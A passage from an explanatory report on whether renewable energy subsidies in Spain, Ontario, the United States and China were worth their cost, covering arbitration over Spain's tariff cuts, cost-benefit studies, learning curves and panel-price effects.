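Many investors had bought plants at prices that assumed the old income, so they could lose money even though a return of 7.4% doesn't look far below what Spain had offered before. The 2007 tariff aimed at returns of up to 8% for solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to make steam, and the premium aimed at 7% to 11%. Antin, a French infrastructure fund, said that in 2011 it put about €139.5 million into a 45% stake in two solar thermal plants near Granada. It sold the stake for about €75.2 million in 2017, and a tribunal awarded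 it €101 million for lost future income.

Spain argues that the loss was smaller. By its figures, one of the two plants received about €15 million more from 2014 to 2020 than it would have under the old rules, and the other received about €11 million less. Spain had an incentive to understate the loss, but its figures are based on the plants' actual output, while the tribunal had to rely on a forecast.

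### The bill from arbitration

Antin could go to a tribunal because Spain had signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take governments to international arbitration. Spain has faced 52 claims over its cuts to renewable subsidies and lost 27 of them, according to *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026). Investors who sued in the Spanish courts lost virtually every case, according to *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025). A Spanish family that had borrowed to buy panels therefore had much less chance of compensation than a foreign fund.

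By October 2026, the companies affected counted 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion, plus more than €595 million in interest and legal costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Gómez and her co-authors give lower figures of 15 to 24 unpaid awards and about $1.5 billion. Spain made its first payment, about €32 million, in June 2025 on an award won by the Japanese company JGC.

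Most of the other investors are from the EU, and EU law makes it hard for them to get compensation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the treaty's arbitration clause doesn't apply when an investor from one member state sues another. In March 2025 the European Commission found that paying Antin would be illegal state aid and told Spain not to pay (*Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation*, 2025).

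Creditors have had more success elsewhere:

- **United States.** The Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal on June 29, 2026, which left in place a ruling that American courts can hear these cases. Four more judgments followed by early October, for a total of 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) puts the enforceable debt at about €935 million.
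- **Australia.** In August 2025 the Federal Court upheld the enforcement of four awards worth €470 million.
- **Singapore.** The High Court ruled in February 2026 that an award of about €290 million was enforceable, Pérez-Llorca's *Arbitration News* (2026) reports. Spain lost again there in October.
- **Belgium.** Courts ordered the seizure of €482.4 million in air traffic payments due to Enaire, a Spanish state company, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*.

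A creditor who wins a judgment against Spain may still not get paid, because American law separately protects many assets of foreign states from seizure, according to the law firm Troutman's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026). Spain also intends to keep contesting enforcement, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

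Even if Spain paid everything the companies claim, about €2.35 billion, the bill would be less than two years of the savings it expected from abolishing the premiums. By that measure, breaking the promise saved money, but this excludes any extra return investors have since demanded to invest in a country that changed its terms.

### What the panels were worth

The fullest early attempt to weigh the costs against the benefits was the Global Subsidies Initiative's *Assessing the Cost-Effectiveness of Renewable Energy Deployment Subsidies* (Bridle and Beaton, 2012), which covered all the solar panels installed in Germany and Spain from 2000 to 2010. Bridle and Beaton assumed that panels last 25 years and that owners receive the tariff for 20 years in Germany and 25 in Spain. They discounted future sums at 3.5% a year after inflation. Their Spanish figures ignore the later tariff cuts.

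| | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff payments committed | €70.2bn | €32.3bn |
| Electricity over 25 years | 292.8 TWh | 122.8 TWh |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour | 24 cents | 26 cents |
| Value of carbon avoided | €0.9bn–34.9bn | €0.5bn–16.2bn |
| Wages from solar jobs | €13.3bn–24.0bn | €2.4bn–4.3bn |

The low values for carbon savings assume that solar replaces gas and that a tonne of avoided emissions is worth €15, while the high values assume that it replaces coal and that a tonne is worth €200. Even the highest benefits fall short of the cost, by about €11 billion in Germany and €12 billion in Spain. Spain got the worse deal because it paid slightly more per kilowatt-hour than Germany, even though its panels produced over a third more electricity per kilowatt of capacity.

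Parts of Bridle and Beaton's method make the subsidies look better. They count all wages as a benefit, which assumes that none of the workers would otherwise have had a job, though they call the result an upper bound. They also assume that Europe's emissions cap didn't cancel the carbon savings. They calculate that the avoided carbon alone would justify the spending if carbon were valued at about €320 a tonne, but they seem to divide a discounted cost by undiscounted tonnes. Their own discounted carbon values imply about €400.

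Other choices make the subsidies look worse. Bridle and Beaton appear to count the whole tariff as a cost, without subtracting the electricity's market value. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity was worth roughly €12 billion in Germany and €5 billion in Spain after discounting. Subtracting it would close the German gap in the most favourable case, but not the Spanish gap. They also leave out the benefit of cheaper panels for later buyers, and say their result is not decisive because that benefit could be large enough to change it.

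### Ontario's expensive contracts

Ontario passed its Green Energy Act in 2009 and began offering 20-year contracts that autumn. It paid 80.2 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for the smallest solar installations, 44.3 cents for large solar farms and 13.5 cents for onshore wind. An earlier programme had paid 42 cents for solar and 11 cents for wind. To qualify, developers had to buy a share of their equipment and labour in Ontario, until the World Trade Organization ruled against that requirement in 2013.

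Ontario's Auditor General examined the programme in the office's 2011 and 2015 annual reports. According to the 2011 report, Ontario, like Spain, was slow to correct a mispriced tariff. Officials had intended investors to earn 11% after tax, but owners of small ground-mounted solar systems could earn 23% to 24% because they received the price meant for more expensive rooftop panels. The government cut the price for ground-mounted systems in 2010, after thousands of people had applied. Paying the original price on those applications added about C$950 million to the programme's costs over 20 years.

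The 2015 report estimated that consumers would pay $9.2 billion more for renewable power over the life of the contracts than they would have under the previous way of buying it. The agency that runs Ontario's grid put the figure closer to $5.3 billion after discounting. The $37 billion that people often cite from the same report is the amount consumers paid above the market price from 2006 to 2014. It includes payments for nuclear, gas and hydroelectric plants, so it isn't the cost of the Green Energy Act.

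Ontario replaced the tariff for large projects with competitive bidding in 2013. The government elected in 2018 cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts, mostly for early-stage projects, and repealed the act at the end of that year. Plants already operating kept their contracts. Since 2021, taxpayers have covered most of the extra cost of those contracts, which lowered electricity bills but not the cost of the power.

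### Overpayment and waste

As in Germany, whatever a tariff pays above the cost of a plant is a transfer from customers to investors, and the country loses only the part that goes abroad. In the example of the 44-cent tariff, the transfer is 13 cents. The other 31 cents pays for labour and materials, and is wasted only to the extent that the plant's benefits are worth less than 31 cents.

Spain's 2008 tariff cut allows a rough estimate of how much it had overpaid. If a rate 30% lower was enough to get plants built, up to 30% of the €32.3 billion commitment, or almost €10 billion, was overpayment. The true share was probably lower, since panels also became cheaper after 2008. The later cuts took some of this money back. The remaining €23 billion or so paid for equipment, labour and normal profits. Subtracting about €5 billion for the value of the electricity and €0.5 billion to €16.2 billion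 for the avoided carbon emissions leaves a real loss of about €1 billion to €17 billion, before counting any effect on the price of later panels. The sudden stop added to the waste. Spain's solar industry association reported 15,000 job losses between summer 2008 and February 2009.

Most of Ontario's $9.2 billion looks like overpayment, because it is the difference between two prices for similar power. Some of it was a real cost, because the local content rule made developers buy equipment they could have bought for less elsewhere. There was also waste, because Ontario often had more electricity than it needed. According to the 2015 report, from 2009 to 2014 the province exported power for $3.1 billion less than it cost to produce and paid generators $339 million not to run. These sums cover all types of plant, so only part of them is due to the renewable contracts.

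### Three faults in the design

The lack of a volume cap did the most damage in Spain. At 44 cents per kilowatt-hour, the planned 400 megawatts would have cost about €230 million a year. By the same calculation, the 3,750 megawatts that developers built cost about €2.1 billion a year. If the tariff had been 30% lower from the start and developers had built as much, the annual bill would still have been about €1.5 billion, more than six times the planned amount. A lower tariff would have attracted fewer developers, but only a cap could have guaranteed a limit.

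Slow price adjustment mattered more in Ontario, where the applications made the error in the small solar tariff obvious months before the price changed. Automatic tariff cuts tied to the number of applications would have reduced the cost without a political decision each time. Germany used a version of this but still overpaid when panel prices fell faster than its formula allowed for.

Spain's third mistake was to promise 25 years of payments while refusing to charge customers enough to cover them. Germany committed more than twice as much money, but put most of the cost on each year's electricity bills, so voters could see it and the government didn't build up a comparable debt. Spain could also have included a right to review returns in the original 2007 terms, rather than adding one in 2013. Investors would probably have asked for a higher tariff, but they would have known about the risk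 before they built.

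## Were American tax credits for wind and solar worth their cost?

The main federal subsidies for wind and solar power in the United States are tax credits, so taxpayers bear the cost rather than electricity customers. The evidence that the wind credit was worth its cost is fairly strong. The case for subsidising rooftop solar is weaker, because it depends much more on whether early purchases made panels cheaper for later buyers.

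### From the 1992 credit to the 2025 phase-out

Wind farms have been able to claim a production tax credit since 1992. Congress set it at $15 per megawatt-hour and linked it to inflation, so it had reached $23 by 2014, as Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney explain in *Investment versus Output Subsidies* (2022). It is now about $30. Solar projects have traditionally claimed the investment tax credit.

Many developers owe too little tax to use the credits themselves, so they bring in a bank or another investor that can. This arrangement wastes part of the subsidy. Johnston, cited by Aldy and colleagues, found that wind developers valued each dollar of production credit at 85 cents.

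The two credits were on course to add $308 billion to deficits over ten years when Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025. The act ended both credits for wind and solar projects that enter service after 2027. It exempted projects that began construction by July 4, 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Projects that start construction after that date can still qualify if they enter service by the end of 2027, although the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies* (2026) presents July 4, 2026 as the end of the credits for projects not yet under construction.

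Projects that met the deadline have longer to enter service. Those that started in 2026 have until the end of 2030 under rules that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued in August 2025, according to EY (2025). Wind farms can claim the production credit for ten years, so the treasury could still be paying for some of them in 2040.

The same rules made it harder to show that construction had begun. Most developers could no longer qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost, and had to start significant physical work instead. Shortly before the deadline, a court threw out IRS guidance on the credits, but Acharya's *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (2026) reports that this probably affected few projects. Developers were already hurrying to start work in time. Many builders of large solar farms had planned ahead, according to Marshall's *5 questions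 answered as solar tax credits phase out* (2026), so the deadline may not have disrupted them much. They still have to finish on time, and Power Technology's *US tax credit transition to reshape wind and solar outlook, GlobalData says* (2026) warned in November that projects that miss key milestones could lose their support.

The deadline set off a rush to build, as Spain's did in 2008. Unlike Spain, the United States did not cut payments to plants already running.

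### How to put a value on a wind credit

The most detailed evidence on whether the credits paid back comes from Hahn and colleagues' study of 96 American policies, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026. They searched 18 economics journals for studies published from 1999 to 2023 that measured how people or firms responded to a policy, and followed up the papers those studies cited. They then valued each response in the same way and calculated each policy's marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which is the policy's benefits to everyone divided by its net cost to the government.

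The analysis of the wind credit starts with three studies of how much investment rises when the credit makes wind power cheaper for developers. Hitaj gives the lowest estimate, that a 1% fall in cost raises investment by 1.13%. The other two estimates are 1.3% and 1.75%.

Hahn and colleagues then estimate how much pollution the extra turbines prevent, using an Environmental Protection Agency model of which power stations in each region cut back when wind output rises. They assume a turbine installed in 2020 runs until 2045, so they also use forecasts of how clean the grid will become. They subtract about a fifth of the pollution savings because extra wind power lowers electricity prices, which leads people to use more electricity.

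They value each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at $193 in 2020 and more in later years. They also estimate how many deaths local air pollution causes in each county and value each life saved at $9.5 million.

To value learning by doing, they combine a learning curve with a demand curve. A 1% rise in the cumulative output of wind power lowers its cost by 0.194%. Hitaj estimates that investment rises by 1.13% for each 1% fall in cost, so annual purchases rise by about 0.22% (0.194 × 1.13). Those extra purchases add to cumulative output, so costs fall a little further.

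This produces two benefits, both of which go into the numerator of the MVPF formula:

MVPF = [1 + (V/p)(−ε) + DP + DE] / [1 + (τ/p)(−ε)]

DP is the money later buyers save because prices are lower. DE is the environmental benefit of the extra equipment they buy at those lower prices. The other terms are the same as in the formula without learning.

Suppose the government raises the credit by enough to pay an extra $1 to wind farms that would have been built anyway. Using Hitaj's estimate, Hahn and colleagues find these effects:

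| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Payment to farms that would have been built anyway | $1.00 |
| Less pollution, from the extra farms | $3.45 |
| Less pollution later, through learning | $1.00 |
| Lower turbine prices later, through learning | $0.46 |
| **Total benefits** | **$5.90** |
| Payment to farms that would have been built anyway | $1.00 |
| Existing credit claimed by the extra farms | $0.35 |
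| Extra tax revenue from reduced climate damage | −$0.08 |
| **Net cost to the government** | **$1.28** |

Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding. The $1 payment counts as both a benefit and a cost. Dividing the $5.90 in benefits by the $1.28 in costs gives an MVPF of about 4.6. The other two studies give 5.3 and 7.5, and the three average 5.87.

These figures are for a small increase in the credit. The researchers also estimate the effect of raising it from zero to 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and get almost the same result, 5.80. The whole wind credit therefore looks worthwhile, not just a small increase in it.

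### Wind passes easily, but rooftop solar depends on learning

The scores change a lot with the assumptions. In the table below, figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the components in Hahn and colleagues' appendix, leaving out the learning benefits. The other figures come from the study itself.

| What the MVPF counts | Wind credit | Rooftop solar subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: $193 a tonne, with learning | 5.87 | 3.86 |
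| $193 a tonne, without learning | 3.85 | 1.45 |
| $76 a tonne, with learning | 3.53 | 2.87 |
| $76 a tonne, without learning | about 2.2 | about 1.0 |
| Benefits to US residents only, $193 a tonne, with learning | 1.89 | 1.18 |
| Conditions when the subsidies were in force, with learning | 6.60 | 2.26 |
| Conditions when the subsidies were in force, without learning | about 3.2 | about 0.5 |

The wind credit scores above 2 in every row that counts benefits worldwide. Even with the lowest carbon value and no learning effects, the estimate is $2.20 of benefits for each dollar spent. With learning and a carbon value of $337 a tonne, the score rises to 9.55.

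Rooftop solar does much worse without learning. At $76 a tonne, a dollar of subsidy produces about a dollar of benefits, which is no better than handing out cash. This is partly because rooftop power cost more than twice as much as power from large solar farms in 2020, so each dollar invested avoided less pollution.

The last two rows use the prices, subsidies and power grids of the places and years the original studies covered, mostly 2007 to 2011 for wind and 2012 to 2014 for solar. The main estimate is instead of what each policy would have achieved nationwide in 2020. The historical rows are more relevant to whether past subsidies paid back, and rooftop solar does much worse in them. Panels were more expensive then, and anyone the extra subsidy persuaded to buy them could also claim large existing subsidies. For every $1 of extra subsidy that went to people who would have bought panels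 anyway, these additional claims cost the government another $1.68, compared with only about 70 cents in the 2020 estimates.

Results also varied widely between programmes. Rebates in north-eastern states scored 4.13 and a Connecticut programme scored 0.65, under the conditions of the time and with learning included. Without learning, the rooftop programmes returned about 50 cents on the dollar on average. As in Germany, the case for the early subsidies depends on how much they lowered the price of later panels.

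The solar results are also weak evidence about the federal investment credit, because the average comes from state programmes in California and the north-east, including Connecticut. Hahn and colleagues calculate a score for the federal credit but leave it out of the average because the study behind it lacked some of the necessary information. They found no study that reliably measured how large solar farms respond to subsidies. If those farms responded as wind farms do, a subsidy for them would score 10.97, the highest of any domestic electricity subsidy in the paper. That is a reasonable guess, since large solar farms were about as cheap as wind by 2020.

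The estimates also carry a lot of statistical uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the wind credit starts at 2.73 and has no upper limit, while the interval for the rooftop programmes runs from 1.97 to 33.89. The wind credit's lead over rooftop solar is therefore less certain than it looks from the averages, although both intervals start well above 1 when learning is counted. Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the results. Studies in this field are about twice as likely to be published if their findings are statistically significant, but correcting for this lowers the wind score only to 5.29.

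The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of an earlier draft in May 2025. Emmerling (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change"*, calls it "an excellent paper" and argues that its method shows things that costs per tonne often miss. Venmans (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change"*, emphasises that the method lets a government rank policies within a fixed budget. Ranking policies is a narrower use than deciding whether a single policy paid back, and the study's rankings are more reliable than its exact scores. Wind credits rank first at all three carbon values, from $76 to $337, while their score nearly triples.

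### Paying for plants that developers would have built anyway

A common objection to the credits is that most of the money goes to projects that would have been built anyway. This objection has support from the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that only about one-third of the subsidized activity happened because of the credits.

Hahn and colleagues' figures for wind are consistent with this. If a subsidy covers 30% of a project's cost and investment rises by 1.3% for each 1% fall in cost, removing the subsidy would reduce investment by about 37% (1 − 0.7^1.3). The high scores for wind don't depend on assuming that the credit caused most of the building.

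The credit can still be worthwhile because fossil power does far more damage than the credit costs. If the credit is $30 per megawatt-hour and a third of the subsidized power exists only because of it, the government pays $90 for each extra megawatt-hour while the credit lasts. Farms claim the credit for only ten of their roughly 25 years, so the cost over their lifetime is about $36 per extra megawatt-hour, before discounting. Hahn and colleagues estimate that generating a megawatt-hour in 2020 caused $90 to $100 of pollution damage in the cleanest parts of the country and $190 to $200 in the dirtiest.

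Low additionality matters more to people who don't care about the gains to developers. Giving no value to payments for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, and leaving out learning, lowers the wind score at $193 a tonne from 3.85 to roughly 3.1. The rooftop solar score drops from 1.45 to roughly 0.8, which means the benefits are worth less than the subsidies cost.

### Why costs per tonne make solar look worse

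Residential solar looks like one of the worst policies in Gillingham and Stock's list of costs per tonne. This is partly because their solar figure is the cost to the government, which includes payments to people who would have bought panels anyway.

Without learning, the components in Hahn and colleagues' appendix imply that the government spends roughly $230 for each tonne avoided through rooftop solar subsidies and $70 for each tonne avoided through wind credits. The rooftop figure is higher than the $193 value of avoiding a tonne, even though the same subsidies have an MVPF of 1.45.

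Which number to use depends on the government's goal. If it only wants to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, it should use the $230 figure and spend the money on wind instead. To judge whether the programme made people better off, it should also count what buyers gained.

Wind looks good on either measure. After subtracting all benefits other than lower carbon emissions, and including learning, its social cost is −$32 a tonne, so the credit would be worth having even if carbon dioxide did no damage.

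A cost per tonne for a single year's panels also leaves out learning. In Hahn and colleagues' main estimate, optimistic assumptions about learning account for more than 60% of the rooftop solar score and about a third of the wind score.

### A natural experiment with upfront grants

Even if wind subsidies are worthwhile, the type of subsidy affects how much electricity the government gets for its money. A temporary change in the law let Aldy and colleagues test this.

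Before 2009, wind developers could in practice claim only the production credit. More than half of the investors who bought into projects for the tax credits left the market during the financial crisis, so in February 2009 Congress let developers take a cash grant worth 30% of their investment costs instead of the credit. This option lasted until the end of 2012. The Treasury made about 400 grants to large wind farms and paid out more than $12 billion.

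Comparing the two groups of farms directly would be misleading, because developers with poor sites had more reason to choose the grant. The researchers therefore first looked at farms that entered service within 12 months before or after January 1, 2009. Developers had chosen the sites and turbines for these farms before anyone had thought of the grant, so a farm's eligibility depended mostly on timing. The researchers then took a larger group of farms built from 2005 to 2012 and identified the older ones whose developers would probably have chosen the grant if it had existed. They measured how the output gap between the two types of farm changed once the grant became available.

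By these methods, farms that took the grant produced 10% to 12% less electricity than they would have with the production credit.

One explanation is that owners who received the credit had more reason to repair broken turbines quickly. The credit raised the average farm's income from each extra unit of power by about 40%. If a farm that would normally generate 1,000 megawatt-hours in a week has broken turbines, it loses $23,000 in credits on top of its lost sales. Owners who took the grant had already received their whole subsidy, so a breakdown lost them only the sales.

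The credit also encourages farms to run when electricity is worth little. On days with low demand and a lot of wind, wholesale prices can fall below zero, so generators pay to supply power. A farm that earns a $23 credit still makes money at −$20, when a farm without the credit would switch off. Aldy and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for one-third to two-thirds of the difference in output. Some of the extra electricity was therefore less useful, but they conclude that the credit was still the better policy.

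That conclusion might not hold where wind supplies much more of the electricity. Aldy and colleagues cite research by Petersen and others on Spain, which had more wind power. Spain switched its existing wind farms from payments for output to payments for capacity, which made people better off overall because farms stopped generating on very windy days when the grid had little use for the power. Such surplus power is one of the costs of fitting wind into the grid, and it grows as wind expands.

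The grants did little to increase the number of wind farms. Only 3% of the farms that received a grant appear to be ones that would not have been built with the production credit instead, though this doesn't mean that the other 97% would have been built with no subsidy. Counting the few farms that needed the grant, the programme reduced the recipients' total output by 4% compared with giving them all the production credit. It also raised the public cost by 3%, or roughly $350 million on $12 billion of grants, so each unit of electricity cost the government about 7% more.

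Aldy and colleagues estimate that an output subsidy could have produced the same electricity from all the wind farms that opened from 2009 to 2012 for 29% less public money. Developers could choose either an investment subsidy or an output subsidy, and the saving would have been larger if all had chosen the investment subsidy. The estimate is a stronger argument against subsidising construction than against subsidising wind power.

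### What Americans got for their money

Even counting only benefits to US residents, the wind credit produced $1.89 in benefits for each dollar the government spent, and the figure for rooftop solar was $1.18. Both figures include learning.

But raising the money also has a cost. Taxing the highest earners costs $1.50 to $2 per dollar raised, and at that rate the wind credit roughly breaks even for Americans, while the rooftop solar subsidies are not worth their cost. Taxing people on low incomes costs about $1 per dollar raised, which makes both worthwhile, although many voters would object to taxing poor households to help homeowners buy solar panels.

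The benefits will also shrink as the grid gets cleaner, because new wind farms and panels will increasingly replace other clean power. On California's relatively clean grid, the wind score for 2020 drops to 3.2. On a grid with no pollution, it would be 1.03, slightly higher than the score for a cash gift.

Renewables supplied 19.5% of US electricity in 2020, and Hahn and colleagues find that wind credits would remain a better use of money than electric car subsidies until that share passed 90%. At 2020 values, each dollar the treasury saves by ending the wind credit costs Americans about $1.89 in lost benefits. The worldwide loss is about $5.87, or $3.85 without counting the cost reductions that come as the industry gains experience.

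## How much of the fall in solar and wind prices did subsidies cause?

The evidence suggests that the early solar subsidies in Germany, Spain and the United States caused a substantial part of the fall in solar prices, though how large a part is very uncertain. Panel prices fell as production grew, but that alone doesn't show that the subsidies were the reason. The subsidies look worthwhile mainly if they made later panels cheaper, and most of that benefit may have gone to buyers outside the countries that paid.

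### Why a learning curve can mislead

Panel costs could have followed a learning curve even if manufacturers had learned nothing from experience. Suppose outside research cuts the cost of panels by 12% every year, while cumulative production grows by 40% a year for unrelated reasons. Production then doubles about every two years, and costs fall by about 23% with each doubling. A plot of cost against production would show a learning rate of 23%, although the true rate is zero.

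Cheaper inputs, such as the purified silicon in panels, could produce the same pattern. Causation can also run from price to sales, because people buy more panels when the price drops for any reason. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) warns that this makes it hard to use learning curves to design policy.

The economist William Nordhaus pressed this objection in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). The usual method can't separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, he argues, so it tends to overstate learning. A little algebra shows why. Let h be the yearly rate at which costs fall for outside reasons, g the growth rate of cumulative production, and b the true learning exponent. Costs then fall at a rate of h + bg. Dividing by g gives the exponent that a fitted curve would show:

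apparent b = b + h/g

In the example, the apparent exponent is about 0.38, which gives a learning rate of about 23%. If half of the fall in costs would have happened anyway, the true exponent is 0.19 and the learning rate is about 12%. A government that believed the higher rate would then expect roughly twice the actual saving from each extra panel it paid for.

Hahn and colleagues attribute the whole curve to learning, so an error of this kind would change their results a lot. With a lower b, their score for American rooftop solar subsidies would fall from 3.86 towards 1.45, the score without learning.

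### Accurate forecasts and a wartime experiment

Defenders of learning curves reply that the curves predict costs well. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and three co-authors forecast energy costs from past trends instead of expert judgement. Baumgärtner and Farmer report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) that such forecasts have done well so far, whereas the large models used in climate policy long overestimated the future cost of renewables. Researchers have also tested this forecasting method on about 60 technologies.

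This is a good reason to use learning curves for forecasting, but a curve can predict prices well without showing what caused them to fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that a forecast based on the passage of time works about as well as one based on production, because production has grown at a fairly steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that a time-based forecast gives a cost for each future year, while a production-based forecast gives a cost for each assumed rate of growth in production.

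A model in which costs fall with time and one in which they fall with production give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down, and subsidies are meant to speed it up. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling with time, but $12 to $15 if costs depend on production and growth slows as the market matures.

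Reverse causality was much less of a problem in American production during the Second World War, when the government ordered ships, aircraft and weapons because it needed them, whether or not they were getting cheaper. Production also rose and then fell, which let Lafond and colleagues separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to each. INET Oxford, the institute where they did the work, concludes in a summary that governments can lower the cost of important technologies by creating demand for them.

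The share may be different for solar panels than for bombers. But the wartime data are good evidence that buying more of something can make it cheaper, and that the simple learning curve can exaggerate the effect.

### How panel makers responded to subsidies

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022), published in *Management Science* in 2023, tests the effect of solar subsidies more directly. It models the panel industry from 2010 to 2015, when the average world price fell by 75%. The model covers 15 firms that made about 70% of the world's conventional panels, and four markets: Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world.

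In the model, firms can spend money to raise the efficiency of their panels, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material per watt, so it costs less to make. Subsidies encourage this investment by increasing sales. Saving one cent per watt is worth $10 million a year to a firm that sells one gigawatt a year, and $20 million to a firm that sells two. Gerarden estimates each round of improvement cost a firm about $109 million.

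The first step was to estimate how sales in each market responded to prices and subsidies. Gerarden then inferred each firm's production cost from its market share, assuming that firms compete by choosing how much to sell:

cost = price × (1 + s/ε)

Here, s is the firm's market share and ε is the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is −1.5, a firm's costs must be 90% of the price if it has 15% of the market, and 98% if it has 3%. Firms with more efficient panels tended to have larger shares, which implies lower costs.

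Estimates of how much efficiency lowers costs have the same problem that Nordhaus described. In a simple comparison, a 1% gain in efficiency appeared to cut costs by 5.4%. The figure fell to 0.9% once Gerarden allowed for the price of purified silicon, and to less than 0.2% in a comparison of firms in the same quarter. Most of the apparent effect came from other things that changed over the same years.

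Finally, Gerarden removed the subsidies from the model. Without them, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity if panels had still become cheaper just as quickly, and 78% less if manufacturers had also cut costs more slowly. In the second case, the price of panels would have fallen by about 25% instead of 75%, so they would have cost about three times as much by the end of 2015.

The 78% figure depends on a bold assumption. Efficiency gains explain only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs, and the main model uses an estimate from the bottom of that range. To get to 78%, Gerarden assumes that subsidies sped up every other kind of cost reduction in the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". The assumption makes a large difference to the benefits:

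| What subsidies are assumed to affect | Benefits of all solar subsidies |
|---|---|
| Sales only | $75bn |
| Sales and panel efficiency | $77bn |
| Sales and every kind of cost reduction | $162bn |

These totals cover 2010 to 2029 and are discounted to 2010. They include gains to buyers and manufacturers and the value of cleaner air and lower carbon emissions, but not the cost of the subsidies.

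The truth probably lies between the last two rows. Subsidies very likely encouraged firms to build bigger factories, an effect the middle row leaves out. Their effect on the price of purified silicon is less clear. Solar manufacturers became its main buyers, so subsidised demand may have pushed the price up at first and then drawn in new suppliers.

Gerarden also ran the model with every country's subsidies except Germany's. Of the extra panels installed because German subsidies had led firms to innovate, 86% were outside Germany. Germany installed most of the extra panels at first, but other markets later grew and overtook it. The 86% figure doesn't measure how much German subsidies lowered prices.

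### What Chinese subsidies added

Chinese firms made about two-thirds of the world's panels from 2010 to 2015, with help from their own governments. A subsidy to a factory can lower the price of a panel without lowering its production cost, because taxpayers cover part of that cost. It can also lower the production cost itself if the factory gains experience or does more research. Gerarden measured efficiency partly to avoid confusing these two effects.

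The main study of Chinese cities' solar subsidies is *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). City governments run much of China's industrial policy, and the researchers found 78 solar subsidies in a database of Chinese regulations. By 2020, 43 of the country's 358 cities had adopted at least one. Most of the subsidies helped people install panels, while 27 supported production, and 12 of those 27 also supported research.

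The researchers compared each of these cities with a weighted mix of cities that had followed a similar path but never adopted a subsidy. Solar firms in the subsidised cities filed 64% more patents, and their output and exports rose too. The increase came mainly from production and research subsidies. Installation subsidies did less for local firms because, as Banares-Sanchez and colleagues point out, buyers can get panels from other cities. Patenting also rose in neighbouring cities, which suggests that the subsidies did more than draw firms away from them.

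To estimate the national effect, the researchers modelled the whole Chinese industry, assuming that firms learn from one another. In the model, the subsidies caused half of the fall in solar prices. The 2025 paper attributes almost two-fifths of the fall in global panel costs to Chinese policies, while a 2026 summary by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues puts the share at about half.

We can't simply add this share to the share attributed to buyer subsidies in Gerarden's model. Chinese cities subsidised factories that sold to subsidised customers in Germany and Japan, and without those customers the factories would have had less reason to expand. When two policies depend on each other, each can be responsible for more than half of the same result.

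China also came late to the technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels reached world markets in large numbers, and about ten times cheaper after that. They credit China with about half of the later fall but only 0.05% of the whole. The 0.05% is misleading because it comes from dividing a fivefold fall by a 10,000-fold one, although successive falls multiply. On a scale that counts each halving of the price equally, a fivefold fall is about 17% of a 10,000-fold one.

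Whether China itself came out ahead depends on what counts as a benefit. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also tested what other subsidies would have achieved for the same money:

| How cities spend the money | Extra revenue per $1 of subsidy | Gain to Chinese energy consumers |
|---|---|---|
| As they actually did | $1.65 | 12% |
| Only on production | $1.69 | 9.2% |
| Only on installation | $1.04 | 11.3% |
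| Mostly on research | $5.24 | 52% |

They conclude that the actual subsidies produced $1.65 of benefits for each dollar spent, or $3.24 with the value of lower carbon emissions. The $1.65 is extra revenue for manufacturers, most of which pays for labour, machines and materials. Those resources could have produced something else, so counting all the revenue overstates the gain, much as Bridle and Beaton did when they counted all solar wages as a benefit. The ranking of the subsidies is more convincing than the exact returns. Research comes out ahead because its results spread to other firms. Halving these spillovers in the model cuts the consumer gain from the research-heavy mix from 52% to 27%.

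The study doesn't settle what happened to innovation outside China. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) uses patent records to compare solar firms there by how much their markets overlapped with those of Chinese exporters. Firms that faced more Chinese competition later patented less, probably because lower prices left them with less to gain from new ideas.

In a preliminary model by Gentile and colleagues, the Chinese subsidies speed up the spread of solar power in the short run but can slow it in the long run if research moves to China from a country that is better at it, and China does not catch up. Gentile and colleagues doubt that research productivity has stayed constant, and Chinese teams now set almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, up from none before 2005. The harm to foreign innovators is therefore better established than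 the long-run slowdown.

### Cheap panels and squeezed manufacturers

China's lead is even larger in silicon wafers, the thin slices that go into solar panels, than in the panels themselves. It has more than 95% of the world's wafer-making capacity, according to Gerarden and colleagues. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *China green tech and its industrial policy*, attributes this lead to foreign technology, state subsidies and fierce competition at home.

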